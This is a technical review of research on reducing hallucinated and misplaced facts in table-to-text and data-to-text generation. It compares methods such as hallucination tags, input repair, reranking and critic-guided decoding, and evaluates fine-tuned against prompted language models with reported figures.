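Most targets are only partly supported by the table, so Rebuffel and colleagues label each word instead of giving the whole target a single tag. Their program scores each word by whether it occurs in the table or often accompanies the same table entry elsewhere in the dataset. It then averages the scores within each statement, so that a whole phrase, such as a birth date, gets the same label. The labels agreed with human judgments for 87.5% of words but identified only about 60% of the hallucinated ones.

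The model has one encoder and three recurrent decoders, for content, hallucination and fluency. At each step t it combines their internal vectors:

d_t = ω_c d_t^c + ω_h d_t^h + ω_f d_t^f

The three weights add up to one. During training, the fluency decoder always has a weight of 0.5. The content decoder gets the other 0.5 when the target word has a "supported" label, and the hallucination decoder gets it when the word does not. The model still trains on complete sentences, but the content decoder learns mainly from the supported words. The user sets the weights when the model generates new texts.

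Changing the weights gives a direct view of the trade-off, because the trained model stays the same. These results are for WikiBio:

| Content weight | Hallucination weight | BLEU | PARENT precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 38.9 | 80.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 79.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 42.7 | 73.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 22.6 | 53.9 |

Going from the first setting to the third raises BLEU by 3.8 points and lowers precision by 7.4. Most of the BLEU gain comes from the step to the second setting, which lowers precision by only 1.4 points, while the step to the third lowers it by another 6. Both scores drop sharply in the last row, so more hallucination does not always bring the text closer to the target description.

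Rebuffel and colleagues chose the second setting and compared it with other systems. The last column gives the share of texts that people rated as fully factual.

| Text | BLEU | Words labelled as hallucinated | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written targets | – | 23.8% | 32.0% |
| Hierarchical encoder-decoder | 45.1 | 10.1% | 55.0% |
| Standard encoder-decoder | 41.8 | 4.2% | not rated |
| Three decoders | 41.6 | 1.4% | 76.6% |
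| Standard, with hallucinated words deleted from training targets | 34.7 | 0.7% | 86.1% |

Among the systems that people rated, those with higher BLEU again produced fewer factual texts. But the three-decoder model had almost the same BLEU as the standard one and only a third as many words labelled as hallucinated. That comparison probably favours the three-decoder model, because the same labels guided its training. Its PARENT precision was slightly lower, at 79.0 compared with the standard model's 79.8. The human ratings are better evidence, but they don't include the standard model.

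Deleting the hallucinated words from the training targets produced the most factual texts, but often left incomplete sentences for the model to learn from. For one table, the model generated only "wayne r. dynes is a professor", omitting his birth date and other occupations.

In a harder test, Rebuffel and colleagues trained models on ToTTo sentences that annotators had not yet cleaned. The three-decoder model had a lower BLEU score than the standard model (18.4 against 21.3), but people rated more of its texts as factual (55.9% against 20.6%). The percentages in this evaluation are all consistent with a sample of 34 texts, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

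### The same approach with T5 and BART

These control methods were first tested on recurrent networks, but *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) applies hallucination tags to BART and T5, with sets of linked facts as input instead of tables. One dataset pairs facts about Australian houses with estate agents' advertisements, which contain many claims that the facts do not support.

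The method combines three tags for low, medium and high hallucination with contrastive learning, which trains the model to represent a target as similar to a paraphrase of it and different from the advertisements for other houses. FactCC, an automatic classifier, then scores how well the input supports each text.

| Data and system | BLEU | FactCC |
|---|---|---|
| Houses: human-written targets | – | 48.5 |
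| Houses: JointGT, based on BART | 3.6 | 49.5 |
| Houses: JointGT with tags | 2.9 | 53.0 |
| Houses: JointGT with tags and contrastive learning | 2.5 | 63.6 |
| Wikipedia: JointGT, based on T5 | 37.9 | 79.9 |
| Wikipedia: JointGT with tags and contrastive learning | 37.5 | 82.9 |

BLEU fell and FactCC rose on both datasets, so the pattern isn't limited to older networks. On the house data, tags alone helped only a little, and most of the gain came from contrastive learning. FactCC is a trained model and can make mistakes, but a separate evaluation of 50 houses with ChatGPT also found fewer hallucinated facts with the full method.

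ChatGPT, also tested as a writer, was more faithful than the fine-tuned models when it received only instructions. When its prompt included three of the noisy advertisements as examples, it began to hallucinate in a similar way. Divergent targets can therefore make a model less faithful even without changing its weights.

### Adding examples to a prompt

Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) examined the effect of examples more closely in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*. Their main model, LLaDA, is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They tested it on 500 ToTTo tables with up to ten examples in the prompt, each a table with its human-written target. They also tested a version lightly fine-tuned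 with QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

Entailment here is the average probability, according to a natural language inference model, that the input supports the generated text.

| Examples in prompt | LLaDA: BLEU | LLaDA: entailment | Fine-tuned: BLEU | Fine-tuned: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25 | 0.781 | 12.09 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 21.54 | 0.623 | 24.15 | 0.355 |
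| 3 | 21.83 | 0.615 | 23.28 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 21.96 | 0.516 | 23.91 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 20.73 | 0.565 | 21.99 | 0.552 |

With five examples in the prompt, LLaDA's BLEU nearly doubled to 22.0, while entailment fell from 0.78 to 0.52. With one example, the fine-tuned model had the highest BLEU in the study, 24.15, but an entailment of only 0.355. With five examples, the fine-tuned and original models had almost the same entailment.

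The two scores also change at different rates. Most of LLaDA's gain in BLEU came from the first example. Going from one example to five added only 0.4 points of BLEU, but entailment fell by another 0.11. The gain from fine-tuning is also uncertain, since none of the differences in sentence-level BLEU between the two versions was statistically significant.

Merimi and colleagues also read 30 outputs per model, generated with three examples in the prompt. They rated 47% of LLaDA's outputs as faithful and 27% of the fine-tuned model's, a difference of about six texts that could be due to chance. Wrong names were more common after fine-tuning, in 40% of outputs compared with 23%.

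A more serious problem is that the human-written targets were never scored for entailment. If they scored only about 0.5, LLaDA's fall from 0.78 to 0.52 would mean that its entailment had also moved closer to that of the human writers.

That is plausible because the models received only the highlighted cells. In one example, the input contains the year 1987, the film *Irupatham Noottandu* and the role Sagar Alias Jacky, but no actor. The actor is Mohanlal in the target and Sivaji Ganesan in LLaDA's output. The inference model gave a probability above 0.999 that LLaDA's output contradicted the input, although the input neither supports nor contradicts either name.

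In ToTTo, the missing name is often in the Wikipedia page title. Parikh and colleagues found that 82 of 100 targets required the page title. When they removed titles and other background information from the input, BLEU fell from 43.9 to 36.9, and for another film their model named someone called Harris instead of the correct actor. In the *Kids in Love* example, TabT5 correctly named Jodorowsky, where LLaDA wrote Maisie Williams.

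Merimi and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence that a trade-off exists when targets are clean. ToTTo's targets are mostly true to the full table and its titles, but many diverge from the inputs that LLaDA received. An example whose target names an actor missing from its input teaches the model to include names that its input lacks. The study also tested no encoder-decoder models. Besides LLaDA, it tested a smaller diffusion model and two older decoder-only models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

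### When the trade-off is real

Closeness to the target conflicts with truth to the table when the target contains statements that the model's input does not support, because a model can match those statements only by guessing. This is clearly the case for WikiBio and the house advertisements, and also for ToTTo when the page titles are missing. How much BLEU falls as accuracy improves depends on the method. On WikiBio, Filippova's tags lowered BLEU by almost 5 points, whereas the three-decoder model scored only 0.2 points below a standard one.

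The trade-off is an artefact when BLEU falls for reasons unrelated to truth. A paraphrase loses points without becoming less accurate. A text also loses points when it leaves out unsupported sentences and becomes shorter, as in Wang's experiment, although the model could have used the space for other facts from the table. Reporting BLEU with and without its length penalty would show the effect of length, and scoring the same outputs against cleaned targets would show how much the original scores depended on unsupported content.

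Correcting an out-of-context number usually makes the output both truer to the table and closer to the target. If the target gives the full model's recall as 82.2, for example, replacing a misplaced 83.7 with 82.2 does both. numericNLG's placeholders raised both BLEU and the share of inferred facts that the table supported. The gain in BLEU may be tiny, because correcting one number changes only a few word sequences in a long description, even when it changes the meaning a lot.

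## Changing the input and checking the output

Some numbers end up in the wrong claim because the model never received the cells that would link them to the right one. In *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter traced errors in ToTTo texts to gaps and ambiguities in the input. They then corrected the inputs by hand and regenerated the texts.

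One of their tables, shown here without its column of vote counts, covers a 1996 race for the US House:

| Candidate | % | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Eleanor Holmes Norton (inc.) | 90.00 | Democratic |
| Sprague Simonds | 7.54 | Republican |

Only four of these cells were highlighted for the model. Slightly simplified, and without the page title, the input was:

`Eleanor Holmes Norton (inc.) [Candidate] Republican [Party] Sprague Simonds [Candidate] 7.54 [%]`

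This string doesn't mark where Norton's row ends. Llama 2 13B, a decoder-only model that the researchers prompted without fine-tuning, wrote that Norton won with 7.54% of the vote and that Simonds received 22.38%. The 7.54 is Simonds's share, used out of context. The 22.38 is invented, perhaps because the model had already used the only available percentage. When the researchers added Norton's party and her vote share of 90.00, the model gave both shares correctly.

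Fine-tuned T5 made a similar mistake about a referendum in Minnesota. The input contained the percentages 53.84 and 46.16 but not the choices they belonged to, "No" and "Yes". T5-base wrote that voters had approved the amendment with 53.84%, on a turnout of 46.16%. Once the input included those two cells, it correctly reported that the amendment had failed and that 46.16% had voted for it.

### Repairing 210 inputs

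Sundararajan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base and T5-large on ToTTo and generated descriptions of 754 politics tables with each. They found errors in 124 texts from T5-base and 86 from T5-large, and corrected the inputs for all 210. They analysed 1,677 T5 outputs in total, including the texts they annotated after the corrections.

| Input problem | Correction |
|---|---|
| Missing cells, as in the two examples above | Add the cells and their headers |
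| Several values in one cell, such as a name, party and vote share | Give each value its own column |
| An unclear header, such as "±" for the change since the last election | Spell out the meaning |
| Several candidates, with the page's subject or the first name listed often taken for the winner | Add missing names, parties and votes |
| A long table, sometimes with nested headers | Keep at most 20 rows and 10 columns |
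| Election results written as sentences inside cells | Separate whatever values can be separated |

The corrections removed most errors of every kind except damaged letters in non-English names:

| Type of error | T5-base before | T5-base after | T5-large before | T5-large after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 12 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Name | 13 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Word | 62 | 20 | 31 | 12 |
| Context | 13 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
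| Non-English letters | 20 | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Date, addition or other | 14 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 134 | 51 | 95 | 41 |

The two models' total errors fell by 62% and 57%. Excluding damaged letters, which have nothing to do with the structure of the table, each model made 73% fewer errors.

These figures probably overstate what the same corrections would achieve across the whole dataset. The researchers changed only inputs that had led to errors, so they could not see whether the changes would introduce errors into texts that were already correct. They also did not compare the corrections with equally large edits that left the problem in place. The method needs a person who can read the full table and recognise what the input lacks.

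Some outputs still made false claims when every number was right. Chuck DeVore came third in a Republican Senate primary with 19.3%, behind Carly Fiorina with 56.4% and Tom Campbell with 21.7%. T5-base first wrote that DeVore had defeated Campbell with 56.4%. After the correction, it put each percentage next to the right name but wrote that DeVore had defeated all the others, including Fiorina. Clearer headers did not always help either. T5-large turned an 11.5-point fall in the Liberal Democrats' vote share into a claim that they "won 11.5% of the vote". With the "±" header spelled out, it wrote, also wrongly, that they lost by 11.5%.

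On 40 difficult inputs, the number of texts whose only fault was an omission rose from none to six for T5-base and from three to eight for T5-large. Errors by Llama 2 13B on these inputs fell from 45 to 11, but its prompts also changed. One prompt for corrected tables included an instruction to find the candidate with the most votes, so the wording may explain part of the gain. The researchers relied on manual annotation and did not measure closeness to the target descriptions.

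### Chart titles and distant labels

In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) studied models that describe charts from the underlying data. In one chart, based on a 2015 survey on road rage among US drivers, 53% of respondents had received a rude gesture and 4% had left their vehicle to confront someone. An earlier system wrote that 4% had received a rude gesture, so it attached the last value to the first label. It also wrote that the survey took place online, which the chart does not show.

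The researchers suspected that two features of earlier input formats encouraged such errors. One format left out the chart's title. For this chart, only the title gives the country, the year and the topic of road rage. A summary normally names its subject, so a model without the title has to fill in these details from what it learned in training. Another format listed all the values first and all the labels afterwards, so in a chart with five bars, each value is five places away from its label. The new format starts with the title and the axis names, then puts each label beside its value.

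T5 was fine-tuned with different formats on a dataset of about 8,100 charts. The contradiction score below is an automatic estimate of how much the output contradicts the target summary, so lower is better.

| Input and training data | BLEU | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier format, no title | 26.1 | 67.8 |
| Earlier format with title | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| New format | 33.9 | 22.3 |
| New format, unsupported training sentences removed | 34.2 | 10.2 |

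Almost all of the fall in contradiction after the format change came from adding the title. The effect of the distance between labels and values is easier to see in a larger dataset, where the earlier input already had titles. In that dataset, adding axis names raised BLEU from 37.0 to 37.6, and placing labels beside their values raised it to 39.8. The contradiction score changed little, from 22.9 to 23.9 and then to 21.3. Shortening the distance therefore brought the texts closer to their targets, but there is little evidence that it reduced false claims.

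When Obaid ul Islam and colleagues read 50 outputs from T5 with the new format, they found none that contradicted the chart. The original system for this dataset had contradicted the chart in 22 of 50 outputs, but that system was not T5, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the format alone. Eighteen of the T5 outputs still contained information that was not in the chart.

### Removing unsupported training sentences

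The remaining inventions probably came from the training summaries, since 20 of the 50 the researchers checked contained unsupported information. They tested this explanation on Autochart, a dataset whose handcrafted summaries contain no hallucinations. After training on the original summaries, T5 produced no hallucinations in 50 outputs. The researchers then used GPT-2 to insert unsupported sentences into the summaries and trained T5 again. This time they found 27 hallucinations in 50 outputs, which is direct evidence that unsupported information in the training summaries can cause a fine-tuned T5 model to hallucinate.

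To clean the real summaries, they passed each sentence to an entailment model based on BART, with the flattened chart as the premise, and discarded any sentence that scored below 0.3. The filter handled only 69 of 100 checked summaries correctly, but training on the filtered data still reduced the number of outputs with hallucinations from 18 out of 50 to 4 out of 50.

The share of paid raters' ratings that reported outside information also fell, from 38% to 17%, and the share that found the numbers to be from the chart rose from 56% to 76%. However, the second question tests only whether the numbers come from the chart, not whether they are used correctly. A rater could answer yes for the sentence about rude gestures, since 4% does appear in the chart. The results are therefore good evidence of less invented information, but not of fewer misplaced numbers.

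Of the scores for similarity to the targets, BLEU rose slightly, from 33.9 to 34.2, while ROUGE-2, which measures shared two-word sequences, fell from 44.8 to 43.7. The researchers filtered the entire dataset, so if that included the test targets, these scores are not strictly comparable. The summaries also became shorter, and 28% had only one sentence.

### Calculating before writing

A complete table may still leave the model to work out which team won or by how much. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Operations Guided Neural Networks for High Fidelity Data-To-Text Generation*, gave this work to a program. Suppose the Heat scored 94 points and the Hawks 95:

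1. The program subtracts the scores, which gives −1, and finds the row with the highest score, which is the Hawks'.
2. A small network assigns the difference to five learned ranges, with a weight for each. Similar differences get similar weights, so the model can learn to use the same verb for a one-point and a two-point win.
3. At each word, a gate λ between 0 and 1 mixes information from the table with information from the calculations.

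If c_table and c_calc are the attention outputs for the table and the calculations, the decoder receives

c = λ c_table + (1 − λ) c_calc

The model learned to use "edge" only for wins by fewer than five points and "rout" for wins by ten or more.

Nie and colleagues added these components to a recurrent encoder-decoder with copying and tested it on basketball headlines from ESPN and on RotoWire. Without the components, the model wrote "nets rally from 17 down to top nets 111 - 111" about a game the Hawks won 114–111. This repeated the losing team's name and score. The full model correctly wrote that the Hawks beat the Nets 114–111.

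Three annotators judged 50 headlines and 45 RotoWire sentences from each system. Using the annotators' average counts, each percentage below is the number of facts the table contradicted divided by the number it either supported or contradicted.

| System | ESPN: copied facts | ESPN: inferred facts | ESPN: BLEU | RotoWire: copied facts | RotoWire: inferred facts | RotoWire: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
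| Encoder-decoder with copying | 9% | 11% | 15.3 | 21% | 29% | 13.5 |
| Results added as ordinary records | 6% | 6% | 13.7 | 23% | 14% | 13.4 |
| Full model | 1% | 2% | 18.0 | 12% | 6% | 14.7 |

The full model was more accurate and closer to the targets. Simply adding the results to the table worked less well. On RotoWire it halved the error rate for inferred facts but did not help with copied ones, possibly because it gave the model more numbers to confuse. This fits the numericNLG results, where T5 made the same false claim about recall even when its input contained the correct comparison. The calculations also did not stop the model from adding facts that the table neither supported nor contradicted. On RotoWire, the average number of such facts fell only from 2.82 to 2.07.

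### Reranking complete texts

Instead of preventing an error, a system can generate several texts and reject the false ones. DataTuner, which Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, developed, generates five candidates with a fine-tuned GPT-2. A classifier then compares each candidate with the data and gives it a score:

s(text) = 1 if the classifier's label is "accurate", and 0 otherwise

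The system chooses a text with a score of 1 if any exists, and breaks ties using GPT-2's ranking. Although GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, the same procedure would work with candidates from T5 or BART.

Harkous and colleagues trained the classifier on correct texts and on versions that a program had damaged by deleting or repeating sentences, inserting sentences from other texts, or replacing a value with another value from the same data. Such a replacement could turn "our full model reaches 82.2 recall" into "our full model reaches 83.7 recall", so the classifier trained directly on out-of-context values.

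Crowd workers compared 150 texts per dataset with human-written references. ViGGO contains remarks about video games, and the inputs in LDC2017T10 are graphs of sentence meaning.

| Dataset | Accurate without reranking | Accurate with reranking | BLEU without | BLEU with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 80.0% | 84.0% | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| ViGGO | 82.7% | 86.0% | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| Cleaned E2E | 90.7% | 92.0% | 43.6 | 43.6 |
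| LDC2017T10 | 77.3% | 78.0% | 37.2 | 37.7 |

Accuracy improved on every dataset with almost no loss of closeness, but the gains were only one to six texts out of 150. Accuracy on WebNLG rose much more when measured by the classifier's labels, from 81.4% to 91.7%, but this measure favours reranking because the same classifier had chosen the texts. The workers did not record types of error, so it is unclear how many misplaced values the classifier caught.

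Reranking also cannot help when all five candidates are wrong, although the classifier's label can still warn the user. The classifier would need different training for long tables, because it treats every omission as an error.

### Judging each token

A wrong number can also be rejected before the rest of the sentence depends on it. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, combined a fine-tuned BART model with a "critic", a classifier that estimates whether the text so far matches the data. For data x and a possible next token yᵢ, the score is

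ln P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x) + λ ln P(match | y₁, …, yᵢ, x)

The first probability comes from BART and the second from the critic. The system scores BART's five most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest score. On WebNLG, λ was 0.25, but lower for the first few tokens, when the critic has too little text to judge. Unlike confident decoding, this method works with an unmodified BART.

Suppose the next token in a description of the mention-detection table is a recall score, and treat each number as one token. BART gives the wrong 83.7 a probability of 0.5 and the correct 82.2 a probability of 0.4. If the critic's estimates of a match are 0.1 and 0.9, the adjusted values are 0.5 × 0.1^0.25 = 0.28 and 0.4 × 0.9^0.25 = 0.39, so the decoder writes 82.2. The ninefold difference between the critic's estimates changes the tokens' relative probability by a factor of only 1.7, so the decoder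 would still write 83.7 if BART gave it twice the probability of 82.2.

Whether the critic detects an out-of-context number depends on its training. The basic version was trained on texts whose last token had been replaced with a random one from another description of the same data or from an unrelated sentence. Some replacements may have been misplaced values, but many came from unrelated texts, so this critic had less training on misplaced values than DataTuner's classifier.

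Five annotators checked 100 WebNLG texts per system. The basic critic reduced the share of texts with a major hallucination, meaning at least one unsupported fact, from 40% to 30%. BLEU rose from 45.1 to 45.5. On a dialogue dataset, the same critic raised an automatic entailment score from 0.748 to 0.796 but lowered BLEU from 11.7 to 9.7.

Lango and Dušek also trained two critics on the fine-tuned BART's own predictions, which should include more plausible mistakes. These critics reduced major hallucinations only to 37%, perhaps because some of the text labelled as mistaken was true. For example, if a ship's target description mentions the engine first, a text that began with the ship's correct length counted as a negative example.

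### Figures from code, wording from a model

Code can check the figures in a finished report, as in *T2R-bench* (2025), but recent systems also use it to produce them. In *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes analysis code, a computer runs it, and GPT-5.1 writes a report from the results. GPT-5.1 also graded 87 of the reports and gave 87.4% of them the highest mark for factuality. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5.1 was grading reports it had helped to write and the study didn't compare the system with any other. Running code makes the calculations more reliable, but GPT-5.1 still has to put each result in the right sentence.

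Qu and Zhang (2026), in *From Data to Insights*, used statistics calculated in Python to help small vision-language models describe charts. This lowered BLEU in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, compared with asking the models directly. They describe the method as on par with existing ones on measures of meaning and factual accuracy. The code works from values that a model has read off the chart, so if the model misreads a bar, the calculation is correct but uses the wrong number.

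Other systems check numbers before they reach the reader. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a program that compares every figure in an AI-written results table with a list of measured values, allowing a difference of 1%. This check can stop an invented number, but a measured value such as 83.7 would pass in the wrong row if the program looked only for a matching value.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) ties each number to a record that specifies an entity, measure, time and value. The model writes the number with the record's identifier, and a program marks the number as verified only if it matches the record's value. If the model writes 83.7 with the identifier for the full model's recall, the check fails. If it uses the identifier for Lee et al.'s recall, the number passes even in a sentence about the full model, because the program does not check the wording.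 A reader could still find the mistake by opening the source details. Solatorio's guarantees are mathematical proofs about the protocol, not measured reductions in error.

*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the language model to writing the connecting prose. A program first builds a list of permitted claims, each with its source, numbers, direction of effect and strength of wording, and code prints the numbers. In one brain-imaging study, 10,041 connections differed between participants with obesity and those of normal weight, but only 8 differed after adjustment for body mass index. The program stores both counts in a single claim, so the report cannot give the larger one without the smaller.

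Like numericNLG's placeholders, this method keeps a number with its context, but here the program also chooses the claims, which makes the output more consistent. When a language model chose the values for a fixed template, only 61.1% of the numbers recurred across runs. Fixing the claims in advance improved this measure by 37.4 percentage points for brain-imaging reports and 20.5 for reports on clinical trials. The measure doesn't cover accuracy, so a system that made the same mistake every time would score perfectly.

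In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), a language model wrote Python rules that turn data into sentences, and the rules then produced the texts without the model. They produced fewer hallucinations than a fine-tuned Transformer, and the quality of the text was between that of fine-tuned BART and that of a prompted language model. But the program cannot describe a type of relation if it has no rule for it.

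## Fine-tuned models compared with prompted large language models

A developer can give a large language model a table and an instruction instead of fine-tuning a network on pairs of tables and descriptions. Prompting avoids fine-tuning on target descriptions, which can teach a model to add unsupported facts. The model still has to link each value to the right row and column, so it may well still misplace numbers. The cleanest test would compare prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same model on the same tables, but most comparisons change the model, its size and its training at once.

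### Fifteen systems on one test set

*Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi, 2024) compares 15 systems on WebNLG, whose inputs are short lists of facts. Thirteen of them had been among the best in a 2020 competition. Of these, three used rules or templates and ten were trained neural networks, mostly versions of T5 or BART. The other two systems, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, were only prompted. Annotators checked 30 texts from each system for omissions, additions and repetitions.

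| Type of system | Omissions per input fact | Additions per input fact | Repetitions per input fact | Average errors per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (3) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 32 |
| Fine-tuned neural (10) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 43 |
| Prompted language models (2) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 48 |

The rule-based systems made the fewest errors. Eight of the ten fine-tuned systems were rated more fluent than any rule-based one, but as a group they were less accurate. The language models added the most superfluous content, even though they had not been fine-tuned for the task.

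The average for fine-tuned systems is misleading, because two of the ten made more than a third of the group's errors. One of the two was based on BART and made 86 errors, but another BART system made only 42, so BART alone can't explain the high count. The six T5 systems averaged 33 errors, almost the same as the rule-based systems, and one T5 system made only 25, the fewest of all 15 systems. GPT-3.5 made 39 errors and Llama 2 made 57, so fine-tuned T5 was typically more accurate than either prompted model on this test.

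The study can't show which systems misplaced more values, because it had no label for a wrong value. By its definitions, an incorrect attempt to express a fact is neither an omission nor an addition. But the annotation notes required some wrong wordings, such as "youthteam" for "youthclub", to be marked as both. A misplaced number could therefore count twice or not at all. Huidrom and colleagues suggest that omissions and additions may have a common cause, but double marking might also explain part of the 0.72 correlation between systems' omissions and additions.

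### Freshly downloaded data

WebNLG's test set had been public for years, so the language models might have seen it in training. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Reference-Based Metrics*, avoided this problem by downloading new data between November 2023 and January 2024. They collected weather data, phone specifications, ice hockey results, health statistics and facts from Wikidata, with 100 test inputs of each kind. Some of the facts may have been in the models' training data, but the dataset had no target descriptions that a model could have memorised. *FreshTab* later applied the same idea to tables.

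The researchers tested three open 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-3.5, prompting each to write a single paragraph without adding any information. Crowd workers and GPT-4 then separately marked words as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or otherwise wrong. The language-model judge in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* uses the same four categories.

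| Model | Texts with an error, by people | Texts with an error, by GPT-4 | Texts with an incorrect fact, by people | Errors per text, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86% | 92% | 53% | 3.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 93% | 54% | 3.85 |
| Zephyr 7B | 76% | 88% | 47% | 2.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 75% | 38% | 1.39 |

Kasner and Dušek concluded that language models made too many errors for practical use without further training. That was a fair judgment of the models they tested, which are now several generations old. Their study included no fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show that fine-tuned models were better. T5-large had a much lower error rate on ToTTo, but it wrote only single sentences there, whereas the models in Kasner and Dušek's study wrote paragraphs of 80 to 115 tokens from inputs of up to about 8,000 tokens.

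The kind of error depended on the data. Descriptions of Wikidata facts, which had the simpler inputs, averaged 0.12 incorrect statements and 1.54 that the annotators couldn't check. Weather forecasts averaged more than eight errors each. The labels don't separate wrong numbers from other incorrect facts, but the annotators' instructions include an example close to a misplaced number, in which a phone's display is 320 by 240 pixels in the data and "a 320x320 display" in the text.

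In early trials, the models also sometimes gave a correct number with the wrong unit. When the input gave a wind speed without a unit, the models guessed one, so the researchers added units to the data. They also tried putting an example text in the prompt without its data, but the models copied names from it into their descriptions of other inputs.

People and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of the words as errors, but they agreed on fewer than 6%. Two human annotators didn't agree much better on individual words. Their error counts were much more similar when averaged over a domain, so the figures are more useful for comparing kinds of data than for finding particular wrong numbers.

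### Larger models with the same fine-tuning

Measuring the effect of model size requires holding the training method constant. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models from five families with QLoRA, the lightweight fine-tuning method that Merimi and colleagues also used. They used five datasets, of which only WikiTableText consists of tables.

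Three students judged whether texts from six of the models contained incorrect or irrelevant facts. Lower percentages are better.

| Model | E2E (restaurants) | DART (linked facts) | WikiTableText (tables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, 0.2 billion parameters | 23% | 32% | 37% |
| T5-large, 0.75 billion | 15% | 22% | 32% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 19% | 25% | 18% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 16% | 22% | 14% |
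| Llama 2, 7 billion | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 12% | 17% | 17% |

The larger model did better in seven of the nine comparisons between models of the same family. On the restaurant and linked-fact data, T5-large did about as well as an OPT model 17 times its size. On the table data, both T5 models did clearly worse than the other four. Size may not be the reason, because OPT and Llama 2 are also decoder-only models and their pretraining differs from T5's.

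Small differences in this table deserve little weight. The students judged 20 texts for each model and dataset and decided by majority vote, so every percentage should be a multiple of five, but most are not.

Mahapatra and Garain also calculated how quickly automatic scores rose with size. If f₁ and f₂ are the scores of a family's smallest and largest models, and m₁ and m₂ are their sizes, the rate is

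AROC = log(f₂ / f₁) / log(m₂ / m₁)

On WikiTableText, T5's score on AlignScore, a trained measure of consistency, rose from 0.40 to 0.45 as the model grew, a rate of 0.09, or about 6% for each doubling in size. OPT's score fell slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48, although its largest model was almost five times as big as its smallest.

In their earlier 2024 study, the same researchers found that larger fine-tuned models often scored slightly lower on faithfulness. The results may differ partly because the newer study's automatic scores mainly compare a text with its target description, so a text can score well for resembling that description as well as for being accurate. The students compared the texts with the data, so their ratings are better evidence that model size helped.

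In a follow-up, *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025) asked what kind of curve connects size and inconsistency. Inconsistency is multiplied by the same factor with each doubling in size under a power law, and with each additional billion parameters under an exponential law. Suppose inconsistency falls from 40% to 32% as a model grows from one to two billion parameters, and continues towards zero. At four billion parameters, it would be about 26% under a power law and about 20% under an exponential law.

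Mahapatra and colleagues found that the exponential law fitted better across three model families and five datasets. This finding describes the shape of the curve. An exponential curve can fall as well as rise, so the finding doesn't mean that errors multiply as models grow, despite the paper's title.

### Fine-tuning or prompting the same model

Llama 2 7B has been studied both fine-tuned and prompted. After fine-tuning, 12% to 21% of its texts contained incorrect or irrelevant facts, while 86% of the texts from a prompted version contained some error. The difference cannot all be credited to fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model wrote shorter texts from smaller inputs, and the annotators of the prompted texts also marked misleading and badly written passages.

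Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Kasner and Dušek cite two studies in which GPT-3.5 ranked behind fine-tuned models on automatic measures, and another in which GPT-4 could be more faithful than fine-tuned models on table-to-text data. These findings are compatible if the automatic measures mainly measure similarity to the reference text.

Experiments that test the same model with and without fine-tuning are more informative. Light fine-tuning lowered the share of faithful texts in the small sample that Merimi and colleagues read. In another experiment, two models fine-tuned for finance produced made-up figures where the original model did not. Neither experiment used T5 or BART. Both suggest that fine-tuning can make a capable model less faithful, but the training data may matter more than fine-tuning itself.

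### Numbers from the wrong column

*T2R-bench* tests 25 large language models on a harder task, writing whole reports from 457 industrial tables. Every model received the same style of prompt, so comparing models from the same family shows the effect of size fairly well.

To measure numerical accuracy, a program turns each group of sentences with numbers into a question. Three code-writing models then calculate the answer from the table. If at least two agree, the program compares their answer with the report. Otherwise it discards the question, which may remove some of the hardest claims.

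| Family | Smaller model | Numerical accuracy | Larger model | Numerical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 34.1 | 70 billion | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 35.5 | 72 billion | 47.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 36.6 | 32 billion | 53.0 |

Larger models were more accurate in all three families, but the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters beat the Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion, so a newer generation can matter more than size. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, larger models were also more accurate within each family, but a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama. TableGPT2, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for tables, scored 34.2 on *T2R-bench*, slightly below the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

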